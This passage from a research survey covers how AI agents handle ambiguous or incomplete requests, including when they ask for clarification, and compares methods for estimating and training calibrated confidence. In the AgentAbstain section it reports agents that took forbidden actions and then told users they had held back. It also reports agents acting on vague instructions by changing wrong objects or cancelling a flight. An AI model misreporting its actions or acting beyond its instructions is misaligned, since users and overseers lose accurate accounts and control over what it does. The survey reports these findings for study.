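The 55% overstates how well the models detected ambiguity, because most of them also labeled many clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B applied the label to clear and ambiguous questions at nearly the same rate. Even for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap was only about 24 percentage points. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it labeled a question ambiguous, it would have done so for 62% of the clear questions.

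The experiment may also understate how often the models would ask for clarification in ordinary use, because the researchers told them to answer directly. The models are old; the newest, GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025. Su and Cardie suspect that training on human preferences discourages models from asking questions, and later experiments try to correct this.

#### The effect of retrieved passages

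Su and Cardie repeated the tests with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on the clear questions and from 46% to 55% on the ambiguous ones, but no model asked for clarification more often. Claude 3.5 Haiku's clarification rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%.

Su and Cardie think the models treated the passages as a sign that a question was answerable, without checking whether it still had several readings. Their figures only partly support this. With passages, GPT-4o recognized 62% of ambiguous questions, down from 80% without them, but it also called only 36% of clear questions ambiguous, down from 62%. The gap between the two rates widened for nine of the ten models. Retrieval therefore seems to have made most models somewhat better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones,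 though also less likely to ask for clarification.

### Do agents know when to hold back?

A wrong guess by an agent can do more harm than a wrong answer to a trivia question, because the agent can spend a customer's money. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents know when not to act, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and hold back from the other, which differs in a single detail of the instruction, the tools or the environment. Holding back means refusing or asking the user, and stopping silently doesn't count.

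An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random would pass at most 25% of pairs on average.

Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. GPT-5.5 scored 52.5% and GPT-4o scored 33.0%. On average, the models acted correctly on 81% of the tasks they should have done and held back correctly on 59% of the others. They were better at noticing missing tools than problems in the request itself, with average scores of 67% for insufficient tools, 51% for missing parameters, 39% for ambiguous actions and 33% for conflicting constraints. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs and each model ran each task once, so small differences between models mean little.

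These results also put an upper limit on how often agents invent a missing detail. Of the tasks each model could do with complete instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to abstain on 24% when a parameter was missing, and Gemini 3 Flash failed on 63%. Some of these failures were runs that stopped silently instead of inventing a value, so the rates of invention are probably lower.

Across all tasks that called for holding back, agents went ahead in about 20% of runs and stopped without explanation in another 18%. In 2.6% of runs, they took the forbidden action and then told the user they had held back. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Agents were no more careful when a mistake would change something than when they only had to write a report.

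### When the instructions are incomplete

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured guessing more directly, in software maintenance. It used 69 tasks, such as deleting an unused branch of a code repository, with 32 versions of each instruction. The correct action stayed the same, but the wording became less clear about what to do or which object to change. The agents could run commands without asking permission.

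When the instruction named its target exactly, agents acted in 71% of runs, and 10% of those runs changed a wrong object. With the vaguest descriptions, they still acted in 60% of runs, and 75% of those changed a wrong object, which is about 45% of all runs with the vaguest descriptions. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

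How often an agent asked for clarification depended on both the model and its scaffold. Across all instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% of runs with one scaffold and 45% with another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs with OpenAI's scaffold, Codex, but in 10.5% with OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suggest that Codex may make asking easier by offering it as a separate tool. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, perhaps because they could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant. But they asked less often when the intended action was very unclear than when it was moderately unclear.

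#### Results for newer models

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models in these studies: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and two DeepSeek V4 models (dated 31 July and 13 August 2026). Each model attempted 48 tasks with four scaffolds. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. A run succeeded if it completed the intended task without breaking any of its rules. With complete instructions, 76.5% of runs succeeded.

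| Unclear part of the instruction | Success when ambiguous | Success when missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, such as which report to produce | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data source to use | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints, such as which files are off limits | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Agents completed 77.5% of the tasks with missing constraints, but every completed run broke a rule that the instructions hadn't mentioned. An agent can follow such a rule only by luck or by asking about it. Agents asked questions in about 9% to 11% of the runs with incomplete instructions when using three of the scaffolds, and in 27% when using the fourth, NullClaw.

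The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with complete instructions and the lowest with incomplete ones. Repeated runs often gave different results when instructions were incomplete. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in at least one of three attempts in 40% of cases, but in all three in only 11%.

### What an answered question is worth

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user about them. One experiment used 100 tasks that involved several software services and that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve at least once in three attempts. After the details were removed, the model solved 47% of the tasks when it couldn't ask the user and 78% when it could.

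Asking more questions did not always lead to larger gains. GPT-5.2 improved from 42% to 74% on the same tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 39% to 71%, a gain of 32 points each, although GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. On a set of software repairs, however, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs and gained 22 points, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found that the choice of questions matters too. They removed information from 250 bug reports, had a model ask a simulated user questions about each, and gave the answers to a separate coding agent. The agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs without answers and 41.6% with the full reports. Answers to GPT-5's questions raised the agent's success rate to 35.6%, recovering about two thirds of the loss. GPT-5 nano asked as many questions, about five per report, but the answers raised the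 rate only to 29.6%. Asking more questions didn't steadily improve results, and the simulated user could answer a smaller share of them as the number grew.

#### The cost of needless questions

A clarifying question interrupts the user and delays the task, and too many can make the user lose confidence in the agent. Pu and colleagues did not measure these drawbacks, but they tested how Sonnet 4.5 responds when a prompt describes how busy the user is. They measured how much being able to ask increased partial progress on the tasks, in percentage points.

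| What the prompt told the agent | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user's time | 186 | 23.3 points |
| The user is waiting to answer, so do not guess | 266 | 25.6 points |
| The user is busy, so assume minor details | 124 | 16.7 points |

The agent asked 80 more questions when told that the user was waiting, but gained only another 2.3 points. When told that the user was busy, it asked 62 fewer questions and lost 6.6 points. Some of the questions it skipped must have been useful, so the agent couldn't reliably tell which details were minor.

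An agent needs to ask about vague requests without also asking about every clear one. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that methods that asked about vague instructions at similar rates could differ substantially in how well they distinguished vague instructions from clear ones.

### When acting without asking makes sense

An agent does not always need to ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request. It can act on one reading and tell the user what it assumed, or give an answer for each reading. Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask when it expects the value of the information to outweigh the disruption to the user.

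Suppose the travel agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the customer means the 11th, and changing a wrong ticket costs £100. Booking the 11th without asking has an expected cost of 0.4 × £100 = £40, so the agent should ask unless the customer would pay more than £40 to avoid the question. If the customer can cancel free of charge until midnight, it may be better to book at once and write, "I assumed you meant tomorrow, the 11th", though this works only if the customer reads the message in time to cancel. The calculation also depends on how accurate the agent's 60% estimate is.

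Wen and colleagues measured how often research agents state their assumptions. They removed details from questions in three benchmarks and gave them to GPT-5.4 and two smaller open models. On the questions with the most detail removed, GPT-5.4 asked the user for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the benchmark. It stated an assumption in 8% to 33% of runs and showed no sign of noticing the missing details in 55% to 74%. The smaller models asked in at most 2% of runs. The agents' citations supported their claims about as well as they did with the original questions, but the reports covered much less of what the user wanted.

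Reports that stated an assumption usually lost more quality than those in which the agent didn't notice a gap in the request. This doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm. Agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious, as Wen and colleagues suggest, and a guess is most likely to be wrong in those cases. The scores also didn't measure how easy a wrong guess was to spot, and making it easy to spot is the main reason to state an assumption.

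A model that answers every reading of a question avoids both the delay of asking the user and the need to guess what they meant. This suits questions with two or three readings better than the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, which have about four on average. Su and Cardie also tested models on rewritten questions that each spelled out one reading. GPT-4.1 answered 55% of these correctly, but it got every reading right for only 21% of the original questions. A complete list of its answers would therefore usually contain a mistake, though perhaps not in the answer the user needed.

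Covering several readings can also dilute a report. When Wen and colleagues replaced the name of a species with "a fungus" in a question about trapping nets, DR Tulu-8B discussed two kinds of fungal structure, and the report's score for covering the original question fell from 0.75 to 0.25. This is only one example. Agents that take actions face a more basic problem. The travel agent can easily describe flights on both Fridays, but if it booked both, it would buy a seat that nobody wants.

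### Simulated users and uncertain labels

In these experiments, programs simulated the users who answered questions. In Pu and colleagues' tests, a language model that could see the original task answered questions about the missing details and told the agent to use its judgment on everything else. Vijayvargiya and colleagues took answers from the full fault report and counted a question as unanswerable if the report didn't contain the answer. They acknowledge that real users may know more or less than the report contains. A real customer might also reply an hour later or repeat an ambiguous answer such as "the usual one".

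Huang and colleagues estimated the value of asking without using a simulated user. They replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the same agent's average result on the complete instructions. This raised estimated success on tasks with missing goals from 12.5% to 36.6%, but it assumes that the user would supply every missing detail.

It is also hard to establish which requests are ambiguous. Some of the questions that annotators labeled clear but Su and Cardie's models called ambiguous may have had a second reading that the annotators missed. Pu and colleagues ran agents on each shortened task to avoid relying on anyone's judgment of the wording. They classed the missing information as critical if every run failed, divergent if some runs succeeded but the outcomes varied, and harmless if all runs succeeded in the same way.

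These labels depend on the agents and the number of runs. An agent that guesses right half the time fails three runs in a row one time in eight, which would make a guessable detail look critical. Agents' results also vary on clear tasks, so a divergent result does not prove that the missing detail caused the variation.

Removing a detail from a request can produce a different request that is also clear. Pu and colleagues give the example of a request to list users aged 18 to 34, with the age range removed. An agent that lists every user has followed the shorter request correctly, so they used a model to filter out such cases.

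## Comparing ways to read confidence from a model without retraining it

An operator who doubts the travel agent's 95% confidence can use several other methods to estimate its chance of being right without changing the model's parameters. Some methods need only the text the model writes. Others need its token probabilities or the values inside the network, which providers of closed models may not release.

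### How each method works

Suppose a customer asks when the Madrid flight leaves and the agent answers "07:10". The check that needs the least computation multiplies the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in that answer. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 would give a score of 0.68. Long answers score lower just because they contain more tokens, so some versions use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.88 here. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so the check adds almost no work.

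Asking a model to state its confidence adds one line of text. In a common two-step version, the model first answers, then gives the probability that its answer is right in response to a second prompt.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed models a question and the model's own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and used the probability of the token for "true" as the confidence. This avoids a problem with using the probability of the original answer, which may be lower because other wordings of the same fact take some of the probability.

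Another approach is to ask the question several times at a temperature above 0 and count how many answers agree. Ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one. Semantic entropy also uses repeated samples, but measures how much their meanings vary.

A probe is a small classifier that takes the network's internal values as input. Developers train it on questions whose answers they have already checked. Once trained, it takes almost no extra compute to run, but it works only on models whose internal values developers can see.

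Rescaling corrects any of these scores using held-out cases with known outcomes. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by a number T, chosen to fit those outcomes. With T = 2, a score of 95% becomes 81% and a score of 80% becomes 67%. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Both methods keep the scores in the same order, apart from ties, so they can improve calibration but do little for discrimination. Lin and colleagues measured this on 300 runs of a question-answering agent. Fitting on 25 labelled runs improved calibration about three quarters of the time, and fitting on 200 almost always did. Discrimination did not improve.

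| Method | Access it needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Text | One line or one short call |
| Asking whether the answer is true | Probability of one token | One short call |
| Agreement among k samples | Text | About k answers |
| Semantic entropy | Text (one version also uses token probabilities) | About k answers, plus comparisons of meaning |
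| Probe | Internal values and labelled examples | Almost none after training |
| Rescaling | An existing score and labelled examples | Almost none after fitting |

Methods that need only a model's text output work through any closed interface. Some closed models, such as GPT-4.1, also return token probabilities. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 don't, so *Why Don't You Know?* could test only text-based methods on them.

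### Semantic entropy on ten answers

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) then used it to find facts that models had invented. The method groups two answers together only if each implies the other, and a second model usually judges whether they do. "It leaves at 07:10" implies "it leaves in the morning", but not the reverse, so these answers go into different groups.

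Suppose the agent answers the question about the Madrid flight ten times, in ten different wordings, and the answers fall into three meanings.

| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| 09:40 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| 12:15 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 1.30 bits. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give ten answers with a share of 0.1 each and an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, the highest possible for ten samples.

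A second agent might give the same time in ten different wordings, such as "07:10", "ten past seven" and "7.10 a.m." Counting wordings would also give this agent 3.32 bits, but its semantic entropy is 0 because all its answers agree. Counting wordings therefore overstates both agents' doubt and hides the difference between them.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate. A meaning with a probability of 10% is missing from about a third of all sets of ten. Ten answers also make 45 pairs to compare.

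### Which scores survive ambiguity

The table gives results for five of the 16 scores in *Why Don't You Know?*, averaged over the paper's five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1. As before, 0 means a random ranking and 1 a perfect one. Semantic density scores an answer by how close its meaning is to the meanings of the other sampled answers.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
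|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Number of different meanings | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

On the clear questions, semantic entropy barely beat the product of token probabilities, which needs no extra samples. But the answers were short and left little room for different wordings, and semantic entropy should help most when wordings vary. How well stated confidence worked depended heavily on the model. On the clear questions, it scored only about 0.43 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, half its score for GPT-4.1. Its score also fell the most when several answers were right.

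#### Why several right answers break the scores

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) explains why the spread of a model's answers is informative when only one answer is right. In the flight example, no departure time has more than 60% of the samples. Whichever time is correct, at least 40% of the samples must be wrong, so high entropy always reflects a gap in the model's knowledge.

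This reasoning fails when several answers are right. Asked to name one component of the fire triangle, a model can correctly say heat, fuel or oxygen. Tomov and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia how often each answer should appear, and get 35%, 36% and 29%. A model that gives each a probability of one third nearly matches these frequencies, but its entropy is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three answers. Now suppose a model, asked which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, gives one third each to insulin, cortisol and dopamine. Its entropy is also 1.58 bits, but it is wrong two thirds of the time. Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula based only on the model's answer probabilities can distinguish such cases.

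The tests used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. A method's score is how often it correctly ranks two questions by the size of the model's error, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91, depending on the model, when questions had one right answer, and between 0.52 and 0.59 when they had several. The score for disagreement among three different models fell from at least 0.85 to chance. Scores for probes fell less, from between 0.65 and 0.80 to between 0.56 and 0.65, but started lower.

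The collapse is partly due to a strict definition of error. Under that definition, a model that always answers "oxygen" is badly wrong because it never mentions heat or fuel, even though that answer would satisfy a user who asked for one component. *Why Don't You Know?* counts any valid answer as right and finds a smaller drop.

#### Requests with several readings

The customer's "Friday" is a different problem, because only one date is right but the agent can't tell which. An early comparison, *MAQA* (2024), found that uncertainty scores lost much less accuracy on ambiguous questions than on questions with several right answers. Even so, the scores can miss a wrong reading, because models tend to settle on one. If the agent chooses the 11th in nine samples out of ten, its semantic entropy is 0.47 bits whether the customer meant the 11th or the 18th.

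One response is to estimate ambiguity separately. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained two small predictors to convert uncertainty scores into a chance of error, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous ones. A third model estimates the probability that a question is ambiguous. If the estimate is 70%, the final prediction weights the predictor for ambiguous questions by 0.7 and the other by 0.3. In tests on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, information about ambiguity improved some scores by more than 10 points on the same ranking scale, converted to run out of 100.

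Recognizing ambiguity is the hard part. On AmbigQA, semantic entropy from Llama-3.1-8B separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of only 0.54. Using values from a middle layer of the network gave an AUROC of 0.73, but customers of closed models can't see those values. On two other datasets, these values did little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.60.

Hou and colleagues' method compares a model's answers to several clarified versions of a request. It needs only the model's text output, but it multiplies the number of answers the model must generate. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) argues that medical question answering needs a faster way to measure ambiguity.

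### Errors that every sample repeats

If all ten samples give a departure time of 09:40 but the flight leaves at 07:10, agreement is perfect and semantic entropy is 0, even though the answer is wrong. Mehta's agents showed the same problem across whole runs, sometimes repeating the same mistake consistently.

How far an operator can trust agreement among a model's answers depends on how often the model is right overall. Suppose a model's answers have near-zero entropy on half of all questions. If it gets 5% of all questions wrong, at most 10% of its low-entropy answers can be wrong, even if every error falls among them. If it gets 40% wrong, that limit rises to 80%. Tomov and colleagues prove a more general version of this limit. An operator therefore needs some checked answers to similar questions, to estimate the model's error rate, before relying on agreement.

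Another score, semantic energy, is meant to detect repeated errors using the raw token scores that the model computes before converting them to probabilities. Staliūnaitė and colleagues explain that these scores can carry information even when every sample gives the same answer. But they aren't available through an interface that returns only text or probabilities. A probe could also catch some repeated errors, because it is trained on checked answers, not on disagreement between samples.

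### Reading confidence from a whole run

Sampling takes a lot of compute in a long run. Drawing ten samples at each of 50 steps requires 500 generations, not counting the work of comparing their meanings. Lin and colleagues add that repeating the whole run may be impossible, because the first run may have sent a message or deleted a file. Systems that monitor live agents therefore tend to use signals that need less compute.

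*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes a method of this kind, Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It computes 48 numbers, called features, that summarize the probabilities of the tokens an agent wrote during a run.

| Group | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Change between steps | 19 | Average rise in confidence, largest drop |
| First and last steps | 14 | Average token confidence at the start and end |
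| Stability | 10 | How much confidence varies among the tokens of a step |
| Structure | 5 | Number of steps, tokens per step |

A logistic regression then multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of 2 gives 88%. Developers fit the weights to finished runs whose outcomes they know. One version uses all 48 features. The other drops those that add little, keeping 5 to 23 on average, depending on the benchmark.

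Zhang and colleagues tested the method on at most 500 tasks from each of eight benchmarks. SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA contain factual questions; MATH500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE require harder reasoning; and GAIA requires planning and tool use. The table compares the shorter version of the method with two alternatives on three of the benchmarks, for agents running GPT-4.1. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

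| Method | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121, 0.655 | 0.454, 0.593 | 0.656, 0.614 |
| Token probabilities in the last step, rescaled | 0.071, 0.698 | 0.139, 0.610 | 0.436, 0.628 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.068, 0.752 | 0.102, 0.706 | 0.031, 0.644 |

Calibration improved most on HLE, a set of extremely difficult questions, but discrimination hardly improved, so the method mainly learned that the agent usually fails. Both measures improved clearly on GPQA. The method also improved both for five other models on SimpleQA, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3.1 and Qwen3-235B. With only 100 to 400 labelled runs, it gave more stable results than larger neural networks that take the sequence of token probabilities directly as input.

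#### Does the calibrator work on new tasks?

A calibrator fitted to one kind of work may not suit another. On GPQA, a calibrator fitted to SimpleQA had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.304, compared with 0.102 for one fitted to GPQA itself. A calibrator fitted to MMLU-Pro had an ECE of 0.504 on HLE. On HotpotQA, however, the SimpleQA calibrator did slightly better than one fitted to HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.070 against 0.082.

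Zhang and colleagues also fitted a general calibrator to seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA. The general calibrator had a lower ECE than one fitted directly to GAIA (0.118 against 0.142) but discriminated less well (AUROC 0.647 against 0.686). Fitting a calibrator directly to GAIA was difficult because there were only 165 tasks.

Some of the calibrator's pooled score may come from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones, partly by run length. In an experiment with subsets of the features, the five structural features alone reached an AUROC of 0.783 on 3,446 runs pooled from the seven benchmarks, compared with 0.843 for all 48 features. The pooled AUROC is also higher than the AUROC on any single benchmark.

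The method computes its features in milliseconds, but it needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with closed models whose providers withhold them. It also needs the finished run, so it can't prevent a wrong booking. Zhang and colleagues suggest applying the same features to unfinished runs, though they haven't yet developed this.

### Checking confidence during a run

Lin and colleagues measured confidence by having the agent state, after every step, the probability that the whole task would succeed. They compared these estimates with the outcome. They tested Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 HotpotQA questions with a limit of six steps, and Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on ALFWorld's household tasks with a limit of 50 steps.

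They compared these reports with a simple forecaster whose only input was the current step number, fitted to the outcomes of other runs. The table gives the pooled ECE and AUROC for three of the four models.

| Model and task | Stated confidence | Step number only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125, 0.591 | 0.046, 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209, 0.533 | 0.021, 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650, 0.293 | 0.009, 0.768 |

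The step number helps predict whether a run will succeed on ALFWorld because successful runs tend to finish early, while failing runs continue towards the limit. An agent still working at step 40 will probably fail. Runs on the easiest type of task averaged 16 steps and 97% succeeded, while runs on the hardest averaged 46 steps and 14% succeeded.

The results on HotpotQA were less clear. For Qwen2.5-32B, the differences were not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence ranked its runs significantly better than the step number did, but was much worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.248. Gemini's runs averaged only 2.7 steps, so the step number carried almost no information.

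Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC of 0.293 means its confidence was usually higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. Isotonic regression reduced its ECE to nearly zero, but only by giving almost every checkpoint the same forecast, about 11%, which makes the forecasts useless for telling which runs will succeed.

Another possible signal is the product of the agent's confidence in each step so far. For Qwen3.5-9B, this product had an AUROC of 0.732, close to the 0.755 for the step number. But the product can only fall as the run continues, so it may reflect little more than the number of steps taken. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any new score with a forecaster that is given the step number. That forecaster must not be given the final length of the run, which is often related to the outcome and isn't available while the agent is working.

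#### How pooling hides late overconfidence

An agent that is calibrated over all its bookings can still be overconfident about those with an unclear date. Similarly, a pooled score can look good when underconfidence early in a run cancels out overconfidence later, when an operator most needs a warning.

Lin and colleagues found that all four models became more overconfident towards the end. The table shows average stated confidence minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

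| Model and task | Early checkpoints | Late checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30.1 | +83.2 |

Gemini's late figure is imprecise because it comes from only 13 checkpoints. Part of the pattern probably comes from which runs reach the late steps. As successful runs finish, the remaining ones are increasingly likely to fail, and the agents don't lower their forecasts enough.

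Rescaling all checkpoints together reduced the pooled ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 for Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. A company that monitors its agents should therefore check early and late steps separately, and record both the size of the error and whether the confidence is too high or too low.

On ALFWorld, by contrast, both models were underconfident about their individual actions on average, and this got worse towards the end. Yet they stated about 85% confidence in the action that was their first mistake, which came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way for Llama-3.1-8B. In about 60% of the runs with a mistake, the agent later got back to needing as few steps to finish as it had before the mistake. But no more than 10% of the runs with a mistake succeeded, because the agents had used up too many of their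 50 steps.

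## Experiments that train models to state calibrated confidence

Rescaling corrects a model's stated confidence without changing the model. Several research groups have instead tried to train models to state better-calibrated confidence. Most start from the reinforcement learning used to produce reasoning models and change the reward.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards leave confidence unchecked

In the usual form of this training, the model attempts a question several times, and a program gives each attempt 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose a model answers a question about a departure time four times and gets it right twice. The average is 0.5, so each right answer scores 0.5 above it. This is true even if the model wrote "95% sure" after one right answer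 and "55% sure" after the other. The reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it doesn't train the model to state confidence accurately. As in right-or-wrong tests, a guess also never scores lower than "I don't know".

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA questions and then asked for its confidence in each answer. Almost all the figures it gave were between 90% and 100%, but only 63% of its answers were right. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which means it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

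### A reward that makes honesty pay

Damani and colleagues propose RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and the reward subtracts the Brier penalty from the usual point for correctness:

Reward = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table shows what this means for an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

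| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Damani and colleagues prove that giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which avoids the penalty, never earns more on average than an honest attempt. For any given answer, the stated confidence affects only the penalty. The penalty is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so the best confidence to state is p, the answer's true chance of being right. The average reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong one.

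The point for correctness is essential because, with the penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 would score 0, while an answer with a 30% chance of being correct and an honestly stated confidence of 30% would score −0.21 on average. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but reduced its accuracy to zero.

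If the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, replaced the Brier penalty, the model would sometimes earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer. The logarithmic penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. An answer with probability p of being correct, stated with confidence p, would earn p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average. This is −0.31 when p is 30%, and it stays below 0 until p reaches about 65%. Below that level, the model would do better to give an answer it knows to be wrong and state a confidence of 0, which earns 0. A larger reward for correctness would narrow this range, but no finite reward would eliminate it.

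Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities, and could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give the invalid answer almost every time and never predicted a draw correctly. With the Brier penalty, it predicted 34% of draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. But the logarithmic penalty didn't cause this problem on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% and ECE was 0.07, so the risk seems to depend on the task. The theorem identifies the response that maximizes the reward, but training may not find that response.

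### Large gains on familiar questions, smaller ones elsewhere

A HotpotQA question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts needed to answer it. Damani and colleagues removed both of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and one of them from another third, so that the model would often lack evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 such questions, once with the ordinary reward and once with RLCR. Each table cell gives the result for the ordinary reward, then for RLCR.

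| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, all evidence present | 63.0%, 62.1% | 0.37, 0.03 | 0.50, 0.69 |
| HotpotQA, evidence removed as in training | 46.0%, 44.4% | 0.54, 0.08 | 0.50, 0.80 |
| Average of six unfamiliar question sets | 53.9%, 56.2% | 0.46, 0.21 | 0.50, 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated miscalibration but lowered accuracy by one or two points. On the unfamiliar sets, an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy remained, and the results varied widely. ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.06 on TriviaQA but rose from 0.09 to 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Both models got about 91% of the CommonsenseQA questions right, so the ordinary model's usual confidence of nearly 100% was close to its accuracy, while the RLCR model's confidence was too low. Even so, the RLCR model's confidence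 separated right from wrong answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.50.

This comparison somewhat favors RLCR, because the ordinary model was not trained to state confidence. A fairer comparison is with a second 7-billion-parameter model that Damani and colleagues trained to judge the ordinary model's answers. Its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA with all evidence and 0.24 on the unfamiliar sets, close to RLCR's 0.03 and 0.21. But its AUROC on the unfamiliar sets was only 0.58, and this approach requires running two models.

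Giving the model half a point for answering "I don't know" worked much less well. That reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%. When Damani and colleagues later made the model answer every question and state its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was 0.31.

The RLCR model also writes a short analysis of its doubts before it states its confidence. Asking the ordinary model for such an analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

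Repeated runs can also reveal overconfidence. If the travel agent states 90% for the 11th in one run and 90% for the 18th in the next, at least one figure is far too high, because the two chances can't add up to more than 100%. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's average confidences in its different answers to a question added up to about 100%. On unfamiliar questions, the totals often exceeded 100%, though by less than the ordinary model's totals did.

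The method also lowered ECE on HotpotQA for two other models of similar size, from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

### Runs in which the reward changed nothing

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, also tried rewarding correctness minus the Brier penalty, using Qwen3-14B and questions from TriviaQA. In the longest run, of 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. They had tuned these runs only lightly, so they conclude only that calibration didn't emerge easily in their setting.

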